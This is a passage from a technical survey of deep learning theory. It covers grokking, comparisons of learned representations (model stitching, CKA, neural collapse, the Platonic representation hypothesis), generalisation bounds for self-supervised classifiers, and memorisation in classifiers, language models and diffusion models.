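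Grokking does not always require the weights to shrink. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues found it without weight decay in a network whose weights were growing, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same in networks trained with Adam. But *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that changing the size of the weights changes the delay in networks where that size sets the scale of the output. The two accounts are partly compatible, because large weights can make a network lazy.

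*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) suggests that generalisation may also be delayed because a classifier's outputs keep growing after it has fitted every training example. The outputs can eventually become so large that rounding errors stop further learning. Preventing this growth led to quick generalisation. The rounding errors may also explain why many networks, including those of Nanda and colleagues, do not grok without regularisation.

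The move from lazy to rich training is less clear in transformers. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, point out a problem with using output scale to test for it. With squared loss and ordinary gradient descent, multiplying the output by $\alpha$ multiplies the size of a step by about $\alpha^2$, so researchers divide the learning rate by $\alpha^2$. Adam largely ignores the overall size of the gradient, so the same correction slows training, making the learning rate a hundred times smaller when $\alpha=10$. In their transformers, a larger $\alpha$ delayed grokking when they made this correction, but a smaller $\alpha$ delayed it when they kept the learning rate fixed. They also found that the features changed throughout training, without an initial lazy phase.

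Grokking does not require feature learning either. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) also reports it in linear regression, where the features are fixed. The theories may therefore describe different versions of the same process, in which training quickly finds a fit that generalises badly and then slowly moves towards a better one. The slow part is feature learning in some networks, but in other cases it may be weight decay or a gradual change in a linear model. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), a 2026 survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola found that support for the explanations varies across tasks, architectures and training settings. The lazy-to-rich account is best supported for two-layer networks trained with squared loss, where theorists can calculate both solutions.

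### Models that are both deep and nonlinear

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues listed finding a simple, solvable model of deep nonlinear learning as an open problem, knowing of a few special cases but no general framework. Theorists have made more progress with nonlinear networks that have one hidden layer. *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (2026) describes a recent solution for such networks, in which feature learning and overfitting happen at separate stages of training when the network is large. This separation could help explain why stopping training early can preserve useful features while avoiding fitting noise. The paper calls the training of deeper networks, particularly on complex data, an open challenge.

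Deep nonlinear networks have mathematical limits in which features change. µP provides one for infinite width, and *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a rigorous one for infinite depth, called neural feature dynamics. Its equations describe how the features and the gradients passing back through the layers influence each other during training. This may be the closest existing model to a theory of deep nonlinear networks, but it is far more complicated than the S-curve formula for linear networks. It is also unclear which infinite-depth limit is most relevant to practice. In networks where each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, dividing the corrections by the number of layers makes the representation change smoothly with depth, whereas dividing them by the square root of that number makes the representation change more like a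 random walk. Simon and colleagues report that transformers reach qualitatively different solutions under the two scalings.

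## Comparisons of the representations inside trained networks

Researchers can't yet calculate the features of the deep nonlinear networks used in practice, but they can record a trained network's activations and compare them with another's. Separate training runs usually end with different weights, so any comparison has to ignore some differences, such as the order of the units in a layer. The results depend a good deal on which differences a method ignores.

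### Joining two networks

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, tested whether part of one network could replace the same part of another. In this method, called model stitching, the first $\ell$ layers of a trained network $B$ feed into the remaining layers of a trained network $A$, and the weights of both stay fixed. One trainable layer $s$ goes between them, because $A$ and $B$ may store the same feature in different units. In convolutional networks, this layer can only form weighted sums of the channels at each position. The stitching penalty is the test error that the swap adds:

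$$\text{penalty}_\ell=\min_s\,\text{error}(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le\ell})-\text{error}(A).$$

Bansal and colleagues joined the first layers of one trained network to the later layers of another. When the networks had the same architecture but different random starts, accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points, whichever layer they were joined at. They then replaced the first layers of a supervised network with layers from self-supervised networks, which are trained without labels. Accuracy fell by at most about five points on ImageNet, and by at most three on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of a photograph and different ones to different photographs.

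A control experiment replaced the first layers of a trained network with those of an untrained network with random weights. The penalty was high when many layers were replaced, so the stitching layer cannot by itself turn useless features into good ones. But the penalty was low when only the first few layers were replaced, so a low penalty in early layers is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing, and agreement in later layers matters more.

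Replacing the first half of a network trained on correct labels with the first half of one trained with 50% random labels barely changed its performance, but this was not true when all the labels were random. Replacing layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with layers from one trained on 25,000 improved its performance.

Other methods compare the activations directly. A common one is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA),

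$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)\rVert^2}{\lVert\operatorname{Cov}(X)\rVert\,\lVert\operatorname{Cov}(Y)\rVert},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the two networks' activations on the same inputs and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 if the two representations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. Between the SimCLR and supervised networks on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the layer, even though the stitching penalty stayed within three points. The two methods measure different things. Adding a thousand units of pure noise to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, while a stitching layer can simply ignore them.

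That tolerance is also a weakness. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined layers at different depths of small ResNets and found that accuracy could be high even when the sending layer came much later in its network than the receiving layer did in its own. They suspect that the stitching layer finds a representation that leads to the same answers but differs from the one the receiving layers normally get. For example, if the sending layer has already sorted the images into ten groups, the stitching layer might only need to produce ten patterns that the rest of the network classifies correctly. A low penalty shows that one representation contains what another network needs for the task, but the two may still be quite different.

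### Neural collapse

The last layer of a classifier often sorts its training images into tight groups. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) that this happens when training continues after the training error reaches zero. The representations of the training images in each class move towards their average, the class mean. The class means become equally distant from their common centre and from each other. The final layer's weight vector for each class aligns with the direction from that centre to the class mean, so the network comes to choose the class with the nearest mean. The change is gradual, and *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that it begins before the training error reaches zero.

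The angle between the class means follows from symmetry. Scale the $K$ centred means to length 1 and call them $m_1,\dots,m_K$. They add up to zero, and every pair forms the same angle $\alpha$, so

$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_i m_i\Big\rVert^2=K+K(K-1)\cos\alpha,\qquad \cos\alpha=-\frac1{K-1}.$$

Two classes point in opposite directions. Three point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120° apart, and four point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, about 109.5° apart. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the angle is about 96.4°. No arrangement can make every pairwise angle larger, because the squared length of the sum of the unit vectors cannot be negative.

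In a simplified model, the loss and weight decay together explain this geometry. The model lets training move each image's last-layer representation $h$ freely, but adds a penalty proportional to $\lVert h\rVert^2$. The penalty stands in for weight decay on the earlier layers, which need larger weights to produce longer representations. If the weights applied to $h$ are held fixed, the cross-entropy loss plus this penalty is strictly convex in $h$, so it has a single minimum. That minimum depends only on the label, so all the images in a class end up with the same representation.

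Weight decay also favours getting a large difference between class scores from short vectors. The score of a class is the dot product of its weight vector and $h$, and for a given score the two vectors are shortest when they point the same way. If they do, all vectors have length $a$, and the weight vectors of different classes are at an angle $\alpha$, the correct class scores $a^2(1-\cos\alpha)$ higher than another. With three classes, this difference is $a^2$ at 90° and $1.5a^2$ at 120°, so the wider angle gives the same difference with a third less squared length. The argument assumes equally many images per class and at least $K-1$ dimensions. Without weight decay, gradient descent's tendency towards wide margins favours the same arrangement.

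This model doesn't use the content of the images, so it would predict the same geometry for random labels and cannot explain good predictions. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the representations of test images did not collapse in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. In several settings, networks whose training images collapsed more performed worse on test images or on other tasks. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes neural collapse as a structure that can improve generalisation, but complete collapse would harm transfer. If a network that separates animals from objects puts every animal at the same point, no classifier that uses its last layer can tell cats from dogs. The features that transfer to other tasks must come from earlier layers or from incomplete collapse.

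### Do large models converge?

Stitching usually compares networks that have seen similar images. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a much broader claim, that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They tested whether two models place the same items close together. Let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be the sets of the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in the two models. The score is the average share of neighbours that the models have in common,

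$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{nk}\Big(|A_1\cap B_1|+\dots+|A_n\cap B_n|\Big).$$

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a set of test tasks also had representations more similar to one another. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the agreement score reached only 0.16 out of 1. At that score, an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours among the 1,024 pairs, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated representations. The agreement is well above chance but far from complete, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

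They suggest three causes. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger models can get closer to the best representation, and networks prefer simple solutions. They also describe an idealised world in which convergence would be exact. Some self-supervised methods learn representations whose inner products match how much more often two observations $a$ and $b$ occur together than chance would predict,

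$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)},$$

known as pointwise mutual information. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities would be the same for pictures and for descriptions, and so would the learned inner products. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". More detailed captions did increase the agreement, as this account predicts.

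### The choice of measure

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that width and depth can make larger models look more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. For independent Gaussian noise with $d$ dimensions and $n$ examples, CKA is roughly $(d/n)/(1+d/n)$, so it rises with width and is about 0.5 when $d=n$. Depth matters because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs that could score highly by chance.

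To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffled which caption belonged to which image many times and recomputed the best match each time. They set a threshold $\tau$ that about 95% of the shuffled scores fall below. A real score $T$ counts only if it exceeds $\tau$, and is then rescaled to $(T-\tau)/(1-\tau)$. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. For example, four items at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as four at 0, 1, 3 and 4, but the gap between the two pairs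 is nine units in the first case and two in the second. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the idealised argument of Huh and colleagues implies that distances should agree too, which their measure does not test.

You, Jang and colleagues objected in September 2026, in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, that this comparison mixes two questions: whether a measure is local or global, and whether it uses distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, to build a global measure without distances. After the correction, the share of links that two models had in common also rose with model size, and its correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, the trend with size flattened for both measures.

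This is good evidence that distances converge less than neighbour relations do. The evidence for global convergence is weaker, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. At least half of its links are therefore between nearest neighbours, and some of the high correlation results from how the tree is constructed.

### Shared statistics as an explanation

Models trained on similar text may learn similar representations simply because the text has the same statistics. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, developed this explanation for word embeddings, simple models that represent each word by a vector. Earlier work had shown that the inner products of these vectors approximate the pointwise mutual information between words.

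Language models often arrange the twelve months in a circle. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months occur together in Wikipedia, relative to chance, depends almost only on the time between them. The table of these values for all pairs of months then looks the same from every month, apart from a shift. The principal components of such a table are always waves. If co-occurrence fades smoothly with time, the strongest pair for month $m$ is

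$$\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12}\quad\text{and}\quad\sin\frac{2\pi m}{12},$$

which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Faster waves have smaller amplitudes and add ripples. Historical years have a beginning and an end, so the same reasoning gives an open curve.

The circle remained when the researchers deleted all the co-occurrences between months from the table. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and their co-occurrences with the months contain enough information to restore the order of the months. Co-occurrences with number words, which have no season, were not enough to restore it.

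The proofs cover only word embeddings, although the predicted shapes also closely matched the internal representations of large language models. Those models adapt to context, which the theory leaves out. For example, when a sentence makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer. For text, shared statistics are a well-supported explanation of why different models learn the same shapes. The evidence across images and text is more limited. Huh and colleagues found that co-occurrence in photographs and in language gives roughly the same arrangement of colours, but that is a single, favourable case. If co-occurrence determined representations completely, distances would also agree, and they mostly don't.

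### The same output from different internals

All these measures compare how networks respond to inputs. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that a network can produce good outputs even when its internal representations are badly organised. They studied small networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so each network draws one image. Every hidden unit can also be displayed as an image, and the network's behaviour on all possible inputs is visible at once.

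Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search without gradient descent, and they trained the other by stochastic gradient descent. The outputs matched, but the hidden units looked completely different. The evolved network came close to representing each regularity once and keeping separate features apart. In the trained network, several disconnected parts performed the same function, and features that should be independent affected one another. Varying a single weight tended to change the image in meaningful ways in the evolved networks, but did so much less in the trained ones.

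The usual comparisons can miss this kind of disorder. CKA doesn't change when a representation is rotated, so it cannot show whether features sit in separate units or are mixed across all of them. Stitching can miss the mixing too, because a linear stitching layer can undo it. But each network in Kumar and colleagues' examples draws only one image, so the examples don't test generalisation to new images. The evolved networks also differ from the trained ones in their whole history, not only in the absence of gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models have the same problem. Their examples do show that networks can produce the same output for every possible input and still differ internally.

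### A bound for classifiers on self-supervised representations

Theorists can say something about generalisation for one use of representations without knowing how the representation works. In *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) studied classifiers built in two steps. A deep network first learns a representation from unlabelled images, and a simple classifier, usually linear, then learns to predict the labels from that representation.

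Their analysis imagines a second run of the classifier in which a small share $\eta$ of the training labels, such as 5%, is random. Let $\text{Train}$ and $\text{Test}$ be the accuracies in the ordinary run, $\text{Train}_\eta$ the accuracy on all training images in the noisy run, and $\text{Wrong}_\eta$ the accuracy on just the images that received a wrong label. All four count an answer as right if it matches the original label. Then

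$$\text{Train}-\text{Test}=\underbrace{(\text{Train}-\text{Train}_\eta)}_{\text{robustness}}+\underbrace{(\text{Train}_\eta-\text{Wrong}_\eta)}_{\text{memorisation}}+\underbrace{(\text{Wrong}_\eta-\text{Test})}_{\text{rationality}} .$$

The robustness gap is the amount by which a little noise lowers training accuracy. The memorisation gap is large if the classifier reproduces the wrong labels. The rationality gap is positive if the classifier does better on an image when given a wrong label for it than when given no label at all, which would be odd. Counting negative terms as zero turns the equation into an upper bound.

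A supervised network that fits all its labels has a memorisation gap of about 95 points on CIFAR-10 with 5% noise, so the bound is useless. The two-step classifiers have much smaller gaps. The table gives values for CIFAR-10 in percentage points. AMDIM is another self-supervised method, and "augmented" means that the classifier also learned from altered copies of the images.

| Representation | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | Robustness | Memorisation | Rationality | Bound from theorem |
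|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 92.00 | 1.97 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 15.75 |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50, augmented | 91.96 | −2.89 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 6.63 |
| AMDIM, own encoder | 87.38 | 6.68 | 2.08 | 5.69 | 0.00 | 70.52 |
| AMDIM, ResNet-101 | 62.43 | 12.46 | 1.22 | 14.26 | 0.00 | 100.00 |

The last column uses a theorem about memorisation. The deep network never sees the labels, so only the simple classifier can store the noise in them. If $C$ measures how much information its predictions contain about that noise, then

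$$\text{memorisation gap}\le\frac1\eta\sqrt{\frac{C}{2n}} .$$

The bound does not depend on the size of the deep network, whereas ordinary bounds have to count the capacity of the whole system, which could have memorised every training image. When the labels were entirely random, a linear classifier on SimCLR features fitted only 22% of them, which supports the distinction.

$C$ is at most the number of bits needed to describe the classifier, but this limit is too loose to be useful. With 50,000 images and 5% noise, the bound is informative only if $C$ is below about 360 bits, and a linear classifier on 2,048 features has more than 20,000 weights. Bansal and colleagues instead estimated $C$ from 20 noisy runs. The 15.75 points for SimCLR correspond to about eight bits. On ImageNet, the same method gave bounds of 47–48 points for two networks whose actual gaps were below one point.

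A small memorisation gap does not guarantee good performance on new images. Suppose someone alters a good representation so that it stays the same on the training images but becomes zero for every other image. The classifier has the same training accuracy and memorises no more than before, but it is no better than chance on new images, so the rationality gap is huge. Bansal and colleagues therefore have to assume that this gap is small, and measuring it requires test images, so the bound does not replace a test set. They do prove that a procedure with a large rationality gap can be made more accurate by adding each new image to the training set with a random label and retraining, although retraining for every prediction is impractical.

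The bound also applies only to the gap, not to the accuracy. With a ResNet-18, SimCLR and the related method MoCo both had a gap of 1.43 points and almost the same bound, but SimCLR's test accuracy was 82.5% and MoCo's was 67.6%. The theorem does not explain why training without labels arranges photographs so that a linear classifier can separate frogs from trucks.

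## Memorisation in large language and image models

Unusual examples with correct labels can be worth memorising, unlike random labels. Language models and image generators can store far more than labels, including whole passages and pictures.

### Why rare examples are worth memorising

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of one species seen from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare. The learner does not know in advance how common each is, and cannot reliably classify a subpopulation until it has seen at least one example from it.

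Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples. Half of all data come from 500 rare kinds, each with a frequency of one in a thousand, and a tenth come from 100,000 outlier kinds, each with a frequency of one in a million. The rest come from common kinds. On average, about 184 rare kinds and 100 outlier kinds appear exactly once in the training set. Memorising the labels of those 184 examples can raise test accuracy by up to 18.4 percentage points, since each rare kind makes up a thousandth of future data. Memorising the labels of the 100 outliers adds at most 0.01 points. One example is not enough to distinguish a rare kind from an outlier, so a learner has to memorise the labels of both to be sure of getting the useful ones.

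Feldman proves that the expected error of any learner satisfies

$$\text{error}\ge\text{lowest achievable error}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb E[\text{number of examples seen once and not fitted}],$$

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E\,[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb E\,[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. The factor $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the kinds that appear once, which is about $0.65/n$ in the example above. Feldman also works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, in which the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error about seven points above the lowest achievable.

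The argument also applies to wrong labels, as long as the label on a one-off example is more likely to be right than any other. It does not justify memorising wrong labels on common kinds of example, because other examples of the same kind show the right label. In Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment with mislabelled cats, fitting such labels did real damage. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical data sets. The theory relies heavily on the assumption that a learner needs to see an example of each kind, but a network with good general features might recognise an unusual bird without having seen one like it.

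### Testing the argument on photographs

Feldman measures how strongly a training procedure memorises the label of example $i$ by

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training with } i]-\Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training without } i].$$

The average memorisation score over examples and data sets equals the expected generalisation gap. Computing the score directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the images. For every image, they compared the networks that had seen it with those that had not. They used the same networks to estimate how much each training image affected each test image.

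About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The theory also predicts that individual training images should strongly affect accuracy on a few similar test images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 ImageNet test images, 2.9% of the total, whose classification depended strongly on a memorised training image, and 1,298 of these depended on only one. On CIFAR-100, removing all the training images in such pairs reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

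This is good evidence that memorising rare examples helps, though the gain is only a few points of accuracy. Some of the benefit is an artefact of how people collected the data. The strongest effects almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of these showed similar objects in unrelated photographs. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests a further benefit, that networks can combine rare features they have memorised separately.

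Feldman and Zhang also retrained just the last layer, on top of a fixed representation learned from all the images. Only 38 CIFAR-100 images then counted as memorised, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Most of the memorisation was therefore already in the representation, which agrees with Maini and colleagues' finding that networks do not store wrong labels in their last layers.

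### How much a language model can store

A language model may predict a passage well because it has stored it or because the passage follows general patterns. To exclude the second possibility, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained $64\times11=704$ bits of information. A compression program that uses a model's predictions needs about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits for a string to which the model gives probability $p(x)$. The model has therefore stored

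$$704+\log_2 p(x)\ \text{bits}$$

about that string. This is zero for a model that treats all strings as equally likely and 704 for one that knows the string perfectly.

GPT-2-style models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters stored more in total as they were trained on more strings, until the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 complete strings. When it was trained on more strings than that, it stored less about each. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for the parameters raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

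The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on what it has to store and how well training works. Morris and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier estimate of about two bits per parameter for facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels. Both the 2025 and 2026 studies found that capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

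Morris and colleagues then trained models on deduplicated web text. With small collections, the models stored individual passages and predicted new text badly. Test loss was highest when the information in the data was close to the model's capacity, and it fell quickly once the data exceeded that capacity. This is double descent with both data and capacity measured in bits. They suggest that a model without room for every passage has to save space by sharing information between passages, and so learns general patterns. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because a larger collection also contains more evidence about the patterns.

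By these figures, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, as one model of this size did, that is 0.002 bits per token, so it cannot memorise the average passage. In the experiments with the most training text, models completed training passages word for word about as often as passages they had never seen. But ordinary training data contain many duplicates, and a model does not have to divide its capacity evenly, so it may still memorise some passages.

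### Which texts models reproduce

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compare training text with similar text that a model cannot have seen. They prompted OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model whose training data are public, with the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones. Predictability therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. For continuations of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

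One test for whether a model has memorised a book uses a later book by the same author as the comparison. A passage counts as memorised if the model gives it a higher probability than any new passage in the later book. By this test, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. Many of the memorised passages still had tiny probabilities, and only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

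Storing most of a novel would not exceed a large model's capacity. Even at 17 bits per token, a novel of 200,000 tokens would take up only about 0.001% of what 70 billion parameters could hold at 3.6 bits each. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of all training sequences, but stresses that these are averages for particular models, data sets and methods.

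A large model can store most of one book and almost none of another. Experiments on small models with random strings could not have revealed this difference, but observing the large model does not explain it. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may have memorised a sentence because the sentence is simple or because it occurred often. Researchers who control the training data can separate these causes, but usually only in models much smaller than commercial ones.

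Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text of models with one and eight billion parameters, and randomly chose how many times each item appeared, from 0 to 256. Memorisation increased with the number of copies, and the larger models needed fewer copies to memorise an item. The same number of copies had less effect when the training text contained 500 billion tokens than when it contained 100 billion. The final model did not retain items whose copies all appeared in the first quarter of training. Copies had more effect when they all appeared in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout training.

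*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the memorisation in another family of models, Pythia, happened early. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but both can be true if the passages that Pythia memorised early kept recurring.

Repetition is the best-supported cause of verbatim memorisation, as *FictionalQA* (2025) notes in its summary of earlier work. The review *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that memorisation grows more than proportionally with the number of duplicates. In one comparison, models trained on the original text generated ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on deduplicated text. Removing duplicates often also improves general performance.

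In several tests by Wei and colleagues, inserting a single copy of test questions in the training data was enough to raise a model's accuracy on those questions. Accuracy on the remaining questions seldom rose; it mostly stayed the same and sometimes fell. This does not contradict Feldman, who predicts a benefit only for closely related cases. By contrast, a model that saw many paraphrases of a biography instead of exact copies could answer questions about the person in forms it had not seen.

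### Memorised and general content in the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to use the curvature of the loss to separate memorised content from general abilities. A memorised passage makes the loss curve sharply in certain directions of weight space, but these directions differ between passages. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the others, its average curvature is only 0.01. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1. Memorised content should therefore lie in directions that are flatter when curvature is averaged over many passages.

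To find these directions, they recorded the activations entering each weight matrix and the gradients at its output. If $v_j$ and $u_i$ are principal directions of the activations and the gradients, with variances $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$, then the loss has a curvature of roughly

$$\lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

along the weight component $u_iv_j^\top$. In one layer of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the flattest half of the activation directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text. The most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. An image classifier trained with 10% random labels showed a similar pattern.

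Removing the flattest components greatly reduced the model's recitation of memorised passages. It also worked on passages that were not used to choose the components, and on these it did better than a method that needs examples of what to forget. The model could still reason logically and answer questions using facts given in the prompt, but it became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts from memory.

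The separation is useful but incomplete, because low average curvature shows only that few inputs use a direction, and a direction that few inputs use can still support a general skill. Merullo and colleagues think that arithmetic and factual recall depend on such directions, whether or not the model has memorised the particular sums and facts.

### Why a perfect image generator would only copy

Diffusion models, which produce most AI-generated images, learn to remove noise. Training adds random noise to each image and penalises the squared error of the network's attempt to remove it. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

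Let the training images be $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_n$, and let $x$ be one of them plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel (real systems also rescale the image). The estimate of the original with the lowest possible training loss is a weighted average,

$$\hat\varphi(x)=\sum_i w_i\varphi_i,\qquad w_i\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-\varphi_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Suppose there are two training images, each a single pixel, with values $-1$ and 1. For a noisy value of 0.2, the best estimate of the clean pixel is about 0.2 when the noise variance is 1, and 0.9999 when the variance has fallen to 0.04. As the noise disappears, the nearest training image gets nearly all the weight, and the picture moves towards it. A network that minimised the loss exactly would therefore only reproduce its training images.

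Trained networks usually produce new images, so they must not reach the minimum of the training loss, where they would copy their training images. The loss contains no penalty for copying, so something else must prevent it. Training may stop before the network has learned to copy, which is implicit regularisation by stopping time. The architecture's inductive bias can also rule out copying.

### Stopping before the network copies

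Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. A network with four million parameters produced good faces after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images $n$, but began to copy only after about $300n$ steps. It therefore generated good, new faces for about 200,000 steps when trained on 1,000 images, and for about 2.9 million steps when trained on 10,000.

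The delay before copying began still grew in proportion to $n$ when every training step used all the images, so seeing each image less often does not fully explain it. Larger sets therefore needed more full passes before copying began, the reverse of what Attri and Guth found for random labels. Wider networks learned to generate good faces sooner but also copied sooner.

Bonnaire and colleagues explain the two time scales by the shape of the ideal denoising function. Networks first learn its smooth part, which is nearly the same for any large sample of faces. The irregular part depends on the individual training images and takes much longer to learn. They confirmed this in a solvable model with fixed random features, where each pattern has its own learning speed, as in neural tangent kernel theory. The speeds of the patterns that lead to good generation do not depend on $n$, while those that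 lead to memorisation fall as $n$ grows. If the training set is large enough relative to the network, the network cannot represent the copying solution, however long it trains.

This resembles Arpit and colleagues' finding that classifiers learn shared patterns before noise, and adds a formula for the delay. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent and networks of at most 16 million parameters. Most diffusion models are trained with Adam. Bonnaire and colleagues also found two time scales with Adam on artificial data, though both were much shorter.

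### Images assembled from patches

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) calculate what a network would generate if it minimised the loss as well as its architecture allowed. They consider two restrictions on convolutional networks. Under locality, the estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch around it, and under equivariance, the network treats every position in the image alike.

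The best estimate under these restrictions has the same form as before, but it compares patches instead of whole images. Each part of the picture moves towards the training patch it most resembles, which can come from any position in any training image. Neighbouring patches overlap, so they must match, but distant ones can come from different images. The result is a mosaic that may not look like any training image. Equivariance alone would allow only shifted copies of whole training images.

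Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of three by three pixels. An unrestricted network could produce only those two images, but the restricted one can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

Kamb and Ganguli ran their formula and the trained networks from the same noise and compared the resulting pictures. On four data sets, with the best-matching architecture for each, the formula explained about 94–96% of the variation between pixels in a typical picture. Agreement on individual pictures is much stronger evidence than a match in average behaviour. However, they had to measure the patch size from the trained networks. It shrinks as the picture takes shape and ends below about five pixels. By then, distant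 parts of the picture no longer influence each other directly, which explains why such networks draw trousers with three legs.

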